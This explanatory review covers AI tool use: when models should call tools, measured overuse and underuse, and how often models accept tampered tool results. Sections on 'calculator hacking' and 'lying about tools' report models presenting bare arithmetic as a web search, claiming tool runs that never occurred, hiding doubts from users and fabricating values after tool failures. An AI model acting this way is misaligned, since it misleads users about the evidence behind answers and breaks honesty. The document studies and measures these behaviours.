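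The site also shows how a correction procedure can fail without anyone noticing. Masnick and Moody, in *grokipedia*, a collection of posts on the website Techdirt, quote a Lawfare investigation, which found that Grokipedia had stopped processing suggested edits in April 2026. The investigators proposed adding that SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June, but their request, like earlier ones from other users, stayed "in review". Monakhova (Монахова), in *Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска*, reported for a Russian news site that Grok has since started reviewing articles again. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, credits the encyclopedia with one strength, which is finding details in obscure parts of the internet.

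### Whether "curated" implies "true"

A fact can be curated and still be false, because curation doesn't guarantee that anyone checked it, that nothing damaged it afterwards or that it is still current. Wikidata curates river mouths and company headquarters in the same way, yet all of the river mouths passed the 2026 audit and only a quarter of the headquarters did.

A better argument for curated stores is that their errors are easier to find and fix than errors in a model's weights. Someone who doubts Roku's address in Wikidata can open the entry, look for a reference, see who added the address and correct it if it is wrong. Every later query to the live database then gets the new address. A model's weights have no entry for Roku that a reader could inspect or edit.

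The record of edits supports this argument. Shenoy and colleagues found that 33% of the removed statements covered by a mandatory rule about types had broken it, compared with 0.08% of the statements that remained. Editors may have removed some of the rule-breaking statements for other reasons, but the difference is so large that they must be finding many of the bad statements.

An error that is easy to fix can still last a long time. Abeysooriya and colleagues point out that sorting a column of gene names takes seconds and brings any dates to the top, but the error rate did not fall in the four years after the problem became widely known. Volunteers also work on what interests them. About 90% of Wikidata's deprecated statements use just five properties, four of which describe objects in space, such as a star's distance from Earth. Statements about other subjects probably go out of date without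 anyone marking them.

Corrections also reach only those who consult the corrected source. Amending a Wikipedia article doesn't change the copy on Grokipedia, the spreadsheet attached to an old paper or the weights of a model that trained on the earlier text. Until it is corrected, an error in a popular database reaches everyone who looks up that fact. Models that learned the same fact from many documents may be less exposed to one editor's mistake, which could explain why some were right about the facts that Wikidata had wrong.

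A model can use named sources and dates only if the tool returns them with the value. Without them, it can't tell a headquarters location that someone confirmed last week from one that nobody has checked since 2019. For the invented country, the density figures of 250 and 300 are both right, so the model has to find out which area the figure is based on and include that in its answer.

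## Choosing whether to call a tool, and which one

A model should call a tool when the call raises the chance of a right answer by enough to justify its cost. Let p be the chance that the model's final answer is right without the tool, and q the chance that it is right with the tool. Let V be how much more a right answer is worth than a wrong one, and c the cost of the call in money and waiting time. The call is worth making when

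(q − p) × V > c

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) derives the same condition by assuming that a model should maximise the expected value of its answer minus the cost of producing it. The value of q is usually lower than the tool's accuracy, because the model also has to write the call and read the result correctly.

Suppose a calculator call costs a tenth of a cent, and the model gets 99.5% of sums right with the calculator. If it gets a certain kind of sum right 60% of the time unaided, the call adds 39.5 percentage points, so it pays for itself whenever a right answer is worth more than about a quarter of a cent. If the model gets that kind of sum right 99% of the time unaided, the call adds only half a point, and a right answer has to be worth more than 20 cents. The call would then be worth making for an invoice, but might not be for a pub quiz.

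| Right without the calculator | Right with the calculator | Gain | The call pays if a right answer is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 99.5% | 39.5 points | 0.25 cents |
| 60% | 98.5% | 38.5 points | 0.26 cents |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 points | 20 cents |
| 99% | 98.5% | −0.5 points | never |

The second and fourth rows assume that the model makes slightly more mistakes in writing the call. This hardly matters for the hard sum, but on the easy one the calculator now causes more errors than it prevents, so the model shouldn't use it even if the call takes no extra time or money. A rough estimate of p is therefore enough when the model is weak at a task. When the model is strong, it needs to know both p and q to within a fraction of a percentage point, although a wrong choice then does little harm unless the stakes are high.

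### Overuse and underuse

Overuse means making tool calls that aren't worthwhile, and underuse means skipping calls that are. Studies usually measure something simpler. In *SMART*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) define the tool overuse rate as the share of all questions on which a model calls a tool even though it can answer correctly without one. If a model can answer 80% of questions unaided and calls a tool on half of those, its rate is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. They found a rate above 50% for Llama 3.1, a small open model from Meta, on GSM8K, a standard set of school maths problems.

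This rate doesn't account for how much a right answer is worth. If a right answer is worth $1,000, a call that raises the chance of getting it by half a percentage point is worth $5, yet it still counts as overuse. The rate also treats lucky answers as evidence that the model didn't need the tool. A model with a 60% chance of getting each of 100 sums right without a calculator will get about 60 right. Any calls on those 60 would count as overuse, although the model had good reason to use the calculator on all 100.

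### Whether models know when they need help

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, tested seven models on six tasks, three with web search and three with a calculator. They compared each model's answers without the tool, with an instruction to use it, and with a free choice. In one task, the models wrote a paragraph about each of 500 names and terms from real ChatGPT conversations. Another model then checked the claims and scored each answer for accuracy from 0 to 1. These are the results for four of the models:

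| Model | No search | Search every time | Free choice (share searched) | Best choice in hindsight (share searched) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion weights) | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

GPT-5.5 searched for about a third of the items and scored no better than it had without searching. It made some searches that didn't help and skipped others that would have helped. The small Llama model always searched. Mistral's model never did, although searching every time would have raised its score from 0.70 to 0.83. The last column overstates what better choices could achieve, because it reports the better of two answers, picked after both were scored. That score would be higher even if the answers differed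 only by luck.

Wu and colleagues asked the models, in separate runs without the search tool, whether they needed help with each item. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, mostly searched for the items on which it had reported needing help, while GPT-5.5 sometimes searched for items on which it had reported needing none. Both models' reports only roughly predicted where searching would improve the answer.

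The models did not choose well with a calculator either, although its output is much more predictable than a search engine's. Several called it for nearly every multiplication, including ones they could do unaided. The small Llama model also tried the word problems with large numbers that Gao and colleagues devised for *PAL*. When it could choose freely, it called the calculator on 97% of them and got 2% right. When Wu and colleagues kept its calls on only 20% of the problems, it got 14% right. For this model q was well below p, because it often failed to use the calculator properly.

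Zeng and colleagues gave models a Python interpreter and tested them on GSM8K. They counted a problem as easy for a model if the model solved it in at least four of eight attempts without tools, and as hard otherwise. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and the average number of tool calls per problem for three commercial models.

| Model | Easy: without → with tool | Calls per easy problem | Hard: without → with tool | Calls per hard problem |
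|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.3 → 95.0 | 0.10 | 11.2 → 17.0 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.0 → 86.5 | 0.86 | 11.9 → 62.9 | 0.88 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.0 → 72.8 | 0.44 | 23.4 → 68.5 | 0.33 |

If a model based its tool calls on how accurate it is without the tool, it would call the interpreter far more often on hard problems. GPT-5.2 called it twice as often on hard problems, but Gemini 3 Pro's call rate barely changed. Claude Haiku 4.5 called it less often on hard problems, even though access to it raised accuracy on them by 45 points.

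Zeng and colleagues conclude that unnecessary calls harm accuracy on easy problems, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. GPT-5.2 made only one call for every ten easy problems, so calls alone could explain its fall of 4.3 points only if more than 40% of them had turned a right answer into a wrong one. Some of the fall probably comes from how the problems were sorted. When problems are classed as easy because a model did well on them, scores on those problems will tend to be a little lower in any new set of attempts, and scores on the hard ones a little higher. But the sorting can't explain gains of 45 or 50 points on the hard problems.

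A finer test avoids most of this difficulty by estimating p from 1,024 attempts at each problem. Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, averaged 2.2 calls on problems it got right more than 90% of the time without tools. Both Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 often made no call on problems they got right less than 20% of the time without tools. Zeng and colleagues think the models wrongly treated these problems as already solved. The same model can therefore overuse a tool on easy problems and underuse it on hard ones, so an instruction to call tools less often would fix only the overuse.

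### Estimating the need from a model's internal state

A model's internal activity can be a better guide to p than its own reports. As the model processes a question, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. Wu and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict from these numbers whether the model would answer badly without help. For most of the six open models, the classifier predicted this better than the model's own reports did.

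Letting the classifier decide when to search raised GPT-OSS-120B's score on the 500 items from 0.72 to 0.76, and Mistral's from 0.70 to 0.79. But on the word problems with large numbers, the same method lowered Mistral's score from 0.51 to 0.43. The classifier was meant to pick out problems where Mistral needed help, but the calculator evidently did not help with them.

The team also trained classifiers to predict whether a call would improve the answer, but these brought only small and inconsistent gains. Whether a model needs help depends on the model and the question, but the gain from a call is harder to predict, because the tool may return something useless or the model may misuse a good result. In terms of the rule, hidden states contain some information about p but much less about q.

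*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) describes a similar method with an even simpler classifier. It also adds an adjustable threshold, so a developer can accept a few more errors in return for fewer calls. Both methods require access to a model's hidden states, which companies generally do not give users of their commercial models.

### Training models to choose better

Qian and colleagues tried to teach models to tell steps that need a tool from steps that don't. They built more than 3,000 questions that mix both kinds of step, in three areas: maths, facts that may have changed, and vague requests that depend on the user's wishes. For example, a question might depend on who runs Apple, which rarely changes, and on the company's latest chip, which often does. GPT-4o split each question into steps, marked the ones that needed code, a web search or clarification from the user,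 and wrote a reason for each choice. The team then trained five open models, with 7 billion to 70 billion weights, on the results.

The trained models used tools 24% less on average, and their performance improved by 37% relative to the best alternative for each model and task. The 37% figure averages very different measures, and the gains in maths were small. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model cut its calls on maths questions from 1.93 to 0.88 per question, and its accuracy rose from 51% to 54.75%, but it had scored 53% with no tools. One of the Mistral models fell from 76% to 69.75% in maths. The gains were more convincing on questions about changing facts, where the same Llama model went from 56% to 67% with about half as many searches.

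Some of the improvement came from asking the user for missing details more often. The vague requests each lacked two to four details, but GPT-4o asked only 1.17 questions on average, while the trained models asked between three and four.

All five models learned from the same labels, although a model with 70 billion weights may easily do a calculation that a small model needs code for. So they probably learned which kinds of step usually need a tool, rather than how accurate they were themselves. This is still useful, because a model can recognise a question about the latest chip more easily than it can estimate its own chance of being right.

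Training can also cause overuse. Developers often train models by trial and error, rewarding them only for correct final answers. This effectively sets c to zero, so training reinforces any call that raises the chance of success, even by one in ten thousand. Zeng and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights this way, and its calls rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem.

Training then continued with a penalty for calls. A correct answer earned 1 point minus 0.05 for each call, and a wrong answer lost 1 point. If a model is right with probability p without a call and q with one call, its expected score is 2p − 1 without the call and 1.95q − 1 with it. A call raises the expected score only if q is more than about 1.026 times p, so a model that is right 90% of the time alone has to reach at least 92.3% with the tool. Calls fell by 66.7% in the model with 7 billion weights and by 60.7% in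 one with 32 billion, while average accuracy changed by about a percentage point in either direction.

### Choosing between tools

When several tools are available, the best choice is the one with the highest q × V − c. Using no tool is also an option, and it costs nothing. Suppose a right answer about a country's population is worth 10 cents. The model's memory is right 55% of the time, a curated engine is right 90% of the time and costs 0.2 cents, and a web search is right 85% of the time and costs 1 cent. The three options are then worth 5.5, 8.8 and 7.5 cents, so the model should query the engine. For a census result published this morning, the engine's q might be close to zero, and the search would be the better choice.

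Models sometimes choose a tool that cannot help. Zeng and colleagues report on a test in which none of the available tools is relevant to the request, so the right choice is to call none. Leading models got this right 80.2% of the time on average, and open models 62.5%.

Zhang, Donnelly and colleagues (2025), in *It’s LIT! Reliability-Optimized LLMs with Inspectable Tools*, also consider how easily a person can find the mistake if the answer is wrong, which the rule leaves out. Their framework, LIT, gives each tool a cost based on how well it performs across different inputs, how easy it is to debug, and how complicated its inputs are. A calculator has a low cost, while a neural network that classifies text has a high one. LIT prompts the model to list up to four ways of solving the problem, add up the costs of the tools in each, and carry out the one with the lowest total cost, without sacrificing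 accuracy.

One question asks what share of patent applications will succeed in each of the first four months of 2013, given the records for 2009 to 2012. Without LIT, the model loads the data (cost 3), computes past acceptance rates (2.236) and runs a statistical forecasting model (8), for a total of 13.236. With LIT, it loads the data (3) and averages the past rates for each calendar month (3), for a total of 6. A reader can check the averages in a spreadsheet but would need some statistics to check the forecast.

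The full test had 1,300 questions about patents and research papers, eight tools and five models that are now old. LIT cut GPT-4 Turbo's average cost from 25.1 to 13.5 on questions that simple and complex tools could answer about equally well, but the cost stayed at about 30 on questions that needed complex tools. Zhang and colleagues report that accuracy improved on most questions.

LIT's costs are judgements, and users can change them. Their sum would have an exact meaning if each cost were −ln r, where r is the chance that the step works. The chance that several independent steps all work is the product of their r values, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum. A step that works 99% of the time would then have a cost of 0.01, and one that works 90% of the time a cost of 0.105. LIT's costs aren't based on measured error rates, and they mix reliability with ease of debugging,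 so users can't tell from totals of 6 and 13.236 how much more likely the simpler solution is to be right. An auditor may reasonably prefer the simpler solution even if it is slightly less accurate.

LIT also shows that a prompt's wording can change which tool a model chooses. Both versions of the test offered the same eight tools and only the prompt differed, although the LIT prompt included worked examples as well as costs. Since a model sees a tool's description but not its code, a developer who exaggerates the tool's accuracy in that description could lead the model to call it more often than it should.

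Models can also choose badly when a tool's description is accurate. Wu and colleagues put the price of a search and the total budget into the description of their search tool. The models responded unevenly and sometimes counterproductively. They often overspent, even when the description included the number of searches they had left, and did not save their searches for the questions where searching would help most. Developers who need to limit spending should therefore enforce the limit in software.

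### Calculator hacking

A model can also call a tool just to appear to use it. In late 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking".

Suppose a user asks for a country's population density. The model recalls a population and an area, sends "12000000 / 48000" to the browser, gets 250 and presents the answer as the result of a search. The division is right, but the model has not looked up either figure. This misleads the user about the evidence, and the user may trust the answer more than one the model openly gave from memory.

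OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) classes calculator hacking as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn rewards in training without doing what its developers wanted. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, write that GPT-5.1 learned to call search superficially. A reward for searching, regardless of what the search found, would encourage this. Calculator hacking was the most frequent misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's comparison of recent models, and the only new kind the company found in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

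Calculator hacking continued in later models, and OpenAI badly underestimated how often it would happen in GPT-5.4. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast a new model's behaviour by taking real conversations with an older model, removing the last reply and having the new model write another. An automated grader, which can also read the model's reasoning, then counts each kind of misbehaviour. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2.

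This was the largest error among 20 categories. The forecast implied a large fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 cases per 100,000, but the rate tripled. Assuming no change would have been much closer. The team had revised its forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, but before any member looked at the real counts.

Williams and colleagues blame most of the error on the simulation, which did not reproduce ChatGPT's real conditions closely enough. When they simulated GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, the largest errors remained, so changes in what users asked could not be the main cause. They suspect the errors came from generating the replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a mismatch they have since corrected. The method does better at detecting that a behaviour exists. OpenAI found that a simulation would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. Sheahan and Carroll found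 it at a similar rate when GPT-5.1 replied to about 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024, so researchers without access to ChatGPT's private data might have discovered it too.

### Claims about tools that never ran

In calculator hacking, the model does call a tool but misrepresents what the call was for. A model can also claim to have run a search or a program when it made no call. OpenAI counts this under "lying about tools", a category that also includes misreporting what a real call returned. Williams and colleagues found 65.0 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 and 206.8 for GPT-5.4, or about one reply in 480. Their forecast of 198.2 for this category was close. The figures don't separate invented calls from misreported results, but the category as a whole was about six times as common in GPT-5.4 as calculator hacking.

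OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a broader figure, finding that GPT-5.2 was deceptive in 1.6% of real traffic before its full release. The figure covers false claims about tools, invented facts, overconfident answers and promises to work in the background. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model receives questions that require browsing, but every browsing call fails, which can lead it to answer as if it had found something.

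A developer can catch an invented tool run without reading the model's reasoning. The software that carries out the calls can keep a log, and if the log contains no call, the tool did not run. Calculator hacking would pass this check because the log contains a browser call. To catch it, the developer has to look at what the model sent to the browser. A bare sum is a clear sign that the model wasn't searching for anything.

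## Accepting a wrong result

A model has to decide whether to use the result a tool returns. Suppose a faulty interpreter gives the invented country's doubling time as 55.9 years instead of 46.6. If the model reports 55.9, it has accepted a wrong result, but that doesn't necessarily mean it trusted the interpreter too much, because it may have had no way to tell that anything was wrong.

### Adoption and override

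A model overrelies on a tool when it depends on the tool's results more than their chance of being right justifies. To test for this, researchers replace correct results with wrong ones, without telling the model, and count the final answers that contain the wrong content. The adoption rate is that count divided by the number of cases in which the model received the wrong content.

A model can have a high adoption rate and still be behaving sensibly. If it has never seen a company's customer list, for example, it has no grounds for rejecting a wrong phone number from it. The override rate is a better measure of overreliance, because it counts adoption only on items that the model answers correctly without a tool. Yang and colleagues use both measures, and include an item in the override rate if the model gets it right without a tool in at least two of three attempts.

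Two models can have the same adoption rate but different override rates. Suppose each receives 100 wrong tool results, 60 of them on questions it can answer unaided, and each adopts 50. If the first model adopts 15 of the 60 and 35 of the other 40, its override rate is 25%. If the second adopts 45 of the 60 and 5 of the other 40, its override rate is 75%. The first model mostly adopted wrong results on questions it could not answer unaided, while the second adopted 45 on questions it could have got right.

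### The broken calculator

Sun and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2024 with a deliberately broken calculator. They generated 300 arithmetic problems with three whole numbers and two operations, such as 9 × (20 + 7), and gave each problem to five models with the calculator's output. The output was wrong in one of three ways. For (2 + 3) × 5, which is 25, the calculator might return 21 (a changed digit), 205 (an extra digit) or −25 (a changed sign).

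The models often copied the broken calculator's wrong number and made up a justification for it. With the plainest prompt, GPT-4 got 76% of the sums right and GPT-3.5 got 23%. Some models did up to 47% worse with the broken calculator than with none.

Models did better when they only had to accept or reject an output. On an even mix of right and wrong outputs, GPT-3.5 judged 79% correctly and GPT-4 92%. So GPT-3.5 could often tell that a number was wrong, even though it repeated such numbers when it had to give an answer itself. Models rejected wrong outputs more often when more of the characters differed from the right answer, but the numerical size of the error mattered much less. They rejected far fewer wrong outputs when the right answer was above a million.

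Sun and colleagues also tested errors they had not planted. In a simulated household, an object detector sometimes mistook one object for another, such as a tomato for an apple, and a planner sometimes proposed moves that would fail. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged these outputs and, with the simplest prompt, scored between 43 and 68 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms.

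All of those models are obsolete, but newer ones make the same mistake. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026), in *When Tools Lie*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 31 easy maths problems and tampered with at most one tool result in each. For example, a tool might return 88/5 instead of 16 for 2x² − 2 at x = 3, or leave out one of the two solutions of a quadratic equation. Haiku's accuracy fell from 100% to 72.4%, and Sonnet's from 100% to 81.5%. These figures are rough, since each rests on fewer than 30 problems. Both models could easily have recovered by doing the calculation themselves or by repeating the call, which would have returned the right value.

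### Fourteen models and three tools

In a much larger study, published in September 2026, Yang and colleagues gave 14 models a web search tool, a sub-agent and a code interpreter, and tampered with the output of all three.

In the search test, the models wrote their own queries and received up to five results. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, had rewritten the relevant results so that a wrong answer fitted naturally into the text. The sub-agent was a second language model that summarised a document in five sentences, so the main model never saw the document. One altered summary of *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer design behind today's language models, said the Transformer used convolution, an older technique, instead of attention.

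In the code test, software multiplied or divided every number in the interpreter's output by a factor that was fixed for each problem. In half the problems, it also reversed the sign. Rerunning a program therefore produced the same wrong number. A model that tested the interpreter with 1 + 1 would have discovered the fault.

| Tool | What was wrong with the return | Adoption rate | Override rate |
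|---|---|---|---|
| Search | A plausible value, such as a former German chancellor as the current one | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Search | An invented name or extreme number, such as the year 54543 | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Search | An answer to another question, such as "11" as the chancellor | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Sub-agent | A false claim in place of a main claim | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent | A false claim added to the true ones | 27.3% | 19.9% |
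| Code | Numbers off by a factor of up to 2 | 35.5% | 33.5% |
| Code | Numbers off by a factor of between 2 and 101 | 24.5% | 22.7% |

(Each figure is the average for the 14 models.)

Override rates differed widely between models, especially with code. GPT-5.4 nano solved 93.6% of the problems without a tool, but reported the interpreter's wrong number on 60.2% of those it could solve. Muse Glimmer solved a similar share unaided, 93.0%, but its override rate was only 4.7%. A model that can solve a problem may therefore still accept a wrong answer to it. When search results contained plausible wrong values, the lowest override rate was 21.3%, for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

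Most of the 14 models are small or mid-sized, so Yang and colleagues repeated the search test with four frontier models on 90 of the questions:

| Model | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.9% | 34.9% |

These models resisted more often than the average of the 14, but they still abandoned about one correct answer in three. The test was too small to rank them because each model answered each question only once with the tool and once without it. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

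Tool errors do more damage when a task combines tools. In a test of six models, each problem required looking up a fact about literature and then using it in a calculation. When the tools returned correct results, the models got more than 98% of the answers right. When both tools returned wrong results, accuracy fell to 26.2% with the sub-agent and code interpreter, and to 19.8% with search and the interpreter.

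On multiple-choice questions about long documents, false reports from a sub-agent had an override rate of 91.9%, which is the study's most striking figure but also its least convincing. The models had not read the documents and got only 40.3% of the answers right without a report. With four options, random guessing gets at least two of three attempts right about 16% of the time, so some of the answers the models seemed to know were probably lucky guesses. A model that is guessing should defer to a report from a sub-agent that has read the document.

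### Which errors get through

Accepting a wrong search result is more understandable when the fact can change. If a model's training data names one chancellor and every relevant result names another, there may have been an election since its training ended. Models adopted wrong values more often for fast-changing facts (76.6%) than for facts that never change (59.7%), but the override rate was nearly the same for both, at 56.1% and 53.9%. Some models switched to a wrong answer even when no later event could have changed the right one. All 14 at first correctly named Laika, a Soviet dog, as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but after reading the altered search results, several named Albert II, a monkey that had reached space earlier without going into orbit.

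Models were much better at spotting a wrong sign than a wrong size. When tools returned numbers off by a factor of up to 2, models accepted 56.3% of those with the right sign and 14.7% of those with the wrong sign. The average of 35.5% combines these two rates. Models also accepted fewer wrong results for addition (13%) than for logarithms (57%).

Half of these errors were smaller than about 10%, and a model can't usually notice an error that small without doing some of the calculation itself. In one problem, the model has to find the logarithm of 637.1 to base 2.5, which is 7.047. If the tool returns 7.4, the result looks reasonable until the model works out that 2.5 to the power 7 is about 610, so the answer must be only slightly above 7.

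### Doubts that don't reach the user

A model may accept a wrong result because it doesn't notice the error, or it may notice the error and accept the result anyway. Yang and colleagues found several signs that models often do the latter, at least with code.

In one comparison, six models received the same wrong numbers in different ways. They adopted 40.2% of the wrong numbers that came from the interpreter, but only 1.8% of those that the user supplied and 3.8% of those that appeared under the heading "Context". Adoption did not drop in this way for search results and summaries. The models adopted 75.4% of wrong search results from the tool and 77.4% of those from the user.

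The two cases differed in more than the source of the number. With the interpreter, the model had instructions to use the tool to solve the problem, and it had written the program that produced the number. When the user supplied the number, the model had no tool to use. The comparison therefore does not by itself show that models stop checking a number because it comes from a tool.

The comparison suggests that the models could screen these numbers, using the right ones and rejecting nearly all of the wrong ones. When the user supplied the right number, the six models answered about 97% of the problems correctly, compared with about 86% when they had no help.

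The models' written reasoning also supports this. Two of the Qwen3 models produce reasoning that researchers can read in full, and Yang and colleagues examined it for the code problems on which these models reported the wrong number. The smaller model's reasoning contained the correct value in 73.0% of these cases, and the larger one's in 64.2%. The reasoning mentioned some conflict or problem even more often, in 87.9% and 96.0% of cases, although these figures include remarks about rounding and formatting. A model may write down the correct value as one of several candidates without believing it, but it still had that value available when it chose the wrong one.

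Models warned users in only 4.2% of the 25,659 answers where they adopted wrong content from search or code. Muse Glimmer wrote two thirds of these warnings, and excluding it lowers the share to 1.5%. The smaller Qwen model gave no warning in any of the 355 code answers where it adopted a plausible wrong number, although its reasoning usually mentioned a conflict.

Finally, Yang and colleagues tested whether models' hidden states differed between right and wrong numbers from the interpreter, using only cases where the model accepted the number. They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the hidden states of three models just after the interpreter returned its number. On problems not used in training, the probes scored 0.993, 0.997 and 1.000, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

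Right and wrong returns therefore produce different hidden states in these models, even when the models respond to both in the same way. This doesn't show that a model represents a return as wrong, because a probe learns from labelled examples and may pick up on something as simple as a surprising sign or size. Information can also be present in the hidden states without affecting what the model writes next. The team tried to make models use such signals by prompting them, training them and altering their hidden states directly, with limited success.

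### Loud and silent errors

Models handle failures much better when the tool reports them. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested this in simulated settings such as a file system, a travel booking service and a trading account. Six models ran 1,920 trials on 24 multi-step tasks. In most trials, software introduced a single fault, and another model judged whether the tested model had treated the result as a problem. Kraishan excluded trials in which the planned fault never occurred, leaving 1,694.

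Three of the faults were obvious: the tool timed out, was no longer available, or rejected a call because the name of an input had changed. In the fourth, the tool gave no sign of an error and returned a value of the right type with the wrong content, such as a number that was off by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing.

| What happened | Agent treated the result as a problem |
|---|---|
| Loud error | 91.3% |
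| Silent error | 58.8% |
| Nothing went wrong | 26.8% |

The rates for the three loud errors were within half a point of one another, although each error calls for a different response. An agent can retry after a timeout, but it has to find another way if a tool has disappeared. This suggests that the agents were responding to the error message itself. To notice a silent error, an agent has to compare the content with something else, such as the size of a fuel tank or an earlier version of a list.

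The 58.8% detection rate for silent errors is only about 2.2 times the rate at which agents reported a problem after a correct result (last row). If one result in 100 were silently wrong and the rest were correct, only about 2% of the agents' reports would concern a wrong result. Some of the false alarms may be mistakes by the judging model, which agreed with a human on 86% of the trials that both assessed.

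Three of the six models were reasoning variants, which work through a problem at length before they act, and Kraishan compared each with an ordinary model from the same family. The reasoning variants reported problems 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. They were no better at completing the task. The differences were clearest for Qwen and much less certain for Claude and DeepSeek, so they may not hold for reasoning models in general.

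Yang and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this. For both sizes of Qwen3, the reasoning version adopted fewer plausible wrong returns from all three tools. With search, the smaller model's rate was 63.1% with reasoning and 81.9% without. But the two studies measured different things. Kraishan judged agents by what they wrote after a result, so an agent that noticed an error and worked around it without mentioning it would count as having missed it. Yang and colleagues looked only at what reached the final answer. Reasoning could therefore make a model less likely to mention a problem and also less likely to repeat the wrong value.

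A tool can also return nothing usable without reporting an error. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, asked models for facts that only a company's internal system could supply, such as an account balance. The tool always failed. Sometimes it reported an error, and sometimes it reported the status "ok" but returned something useless, such as "#Zx!!" instead of a balance. The researchers counted an answer as dishonest if it stated a value that the tool's output couldn't support, or gave a false reason for not stating one.

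Their main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is no longer current. When instructed to base its answer on the tool's value, it gave no dishonest answers if the tool reported an error. When the status was "ok", the rate of dishonest answers was 45.3% if the value had been blacked out, 23.3% if it was garbled, and 3.5% if the response broke off before reaching it. The model apparently went wrong most often when something filled the place where it expected an answer. The difficulty of the question doesn't excuse these answers, because the model only had to report that the lookup had failed.

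### The base-rate objection

Real calculators and interpreters almost never fail, so a model that accepts whatever they return will nearly always be right. This policy works because the tools are reliable, but the experiments make them unreliable and then count the policy as a fault. Suppose an interpreter returns a wrong value once in 10,000 runs, and a model working alone is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, the interpreter is about 1,100 times as likely as the model to be right when they disagree. Over 10,000 questions, always siding with the interpreter would lead to about one mistake, compared with about 1,000 if the model always kept its own answer.

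Some of Yang and colleagues' results support this objection. Six models clearly benefited from trusting the interpreter, getting 99.8% of the problems right when it returned correct results, compared with about 86% without it. The objection also applies to the override rate, because a model can't know while answering a question that it would have got it right without the tool. If a model is usually right about logarithms and the interpreter is almost always right, a small difference between their answers should make the model doubt its own.

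The objection therefore explains a good part of the 33.5% override rate for code, but not why models accept absurd values. A tool's record is evidence about whether its next result is right, but so is the content of that result, which can outweigh any record. For example, a positive number raised to a power is never negative, so a negative result must be wrong even if the tool has been right a million times. Models adopted nearly a quarter of the numbers that were off by a factor of 2 to 101, and did so almost as often on problems they could solve themselves. A few models reported a number as the name of a chancellor.

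The objection doesn't justify keeping quiet either. A model that works out 46.6 and then receives 55.9 from the interpreter might reasonably report the interpreter's figure, but it could add a sentence about the discrepancy. If the odds really were 1,100 to 1 that the mistake was the model's, nearly all such warnings would be false alarms, and it would be fair to leave them out. But the interpreter's result is often less reliable than that.

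An interpreter's output is only as reliable as the program it runs, so the base rate for interpreters is the wrong one to use. Even Claude Opus 4.6's programs failed on more than a fifth of one set of algorithmic problems. Search results likewise depend on their sources. The plausible errors in the search test, such as describing a former chancellor as the current one, are the kind an old web page would contain. Real searches usually return a mix of old and new pages, but in the experiment every relevant result supported the same wrong answer, which gave the models more reason to believe it.

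Tampered outputs may be easier to catch than the errors that occur in practice. In the tampering experiments, the program was usually right and only the output was wrong, so the output conflicted with what the model expected. A model that has misread the question may see no such conflict when it runs its own faulty program, and the experiments don't show how models respond in that case.

Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, tested how small Qwen2.5 models respond to a tool's own mistakes, without any tampering. The tool guesses a research paper's subject from its text and its links to other papers. The tool was 71% accurate when most of the linked papers shared the paper's subject, but only 30% accurate when few did. The largest model tested, with 7 billion weights, gave the same answer as the tool at least 97.6% of the time in both situations.

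This shows that a model may accept nearly all of a tool's answers even when the tool's record isn't near-perfect. But it is weaker evidence of overreliance than Wang and Vemuri suggest, because deferring to the tool improved the model's answers. On its own, the model was right only 42% and 16% of the time in the same two situations. They also point out that looking up the subjects of linked papers was 81% accurate in the first situation, which was better than the tool, but only a separate version of the agent could do this, not the one that deferred to the tool. Stronger evidence of overreliance is that in 83% of cases the model made a single call and took the answer, even though it had enough calls left to request a score meant to flag papers the tool was likely to get wrong.

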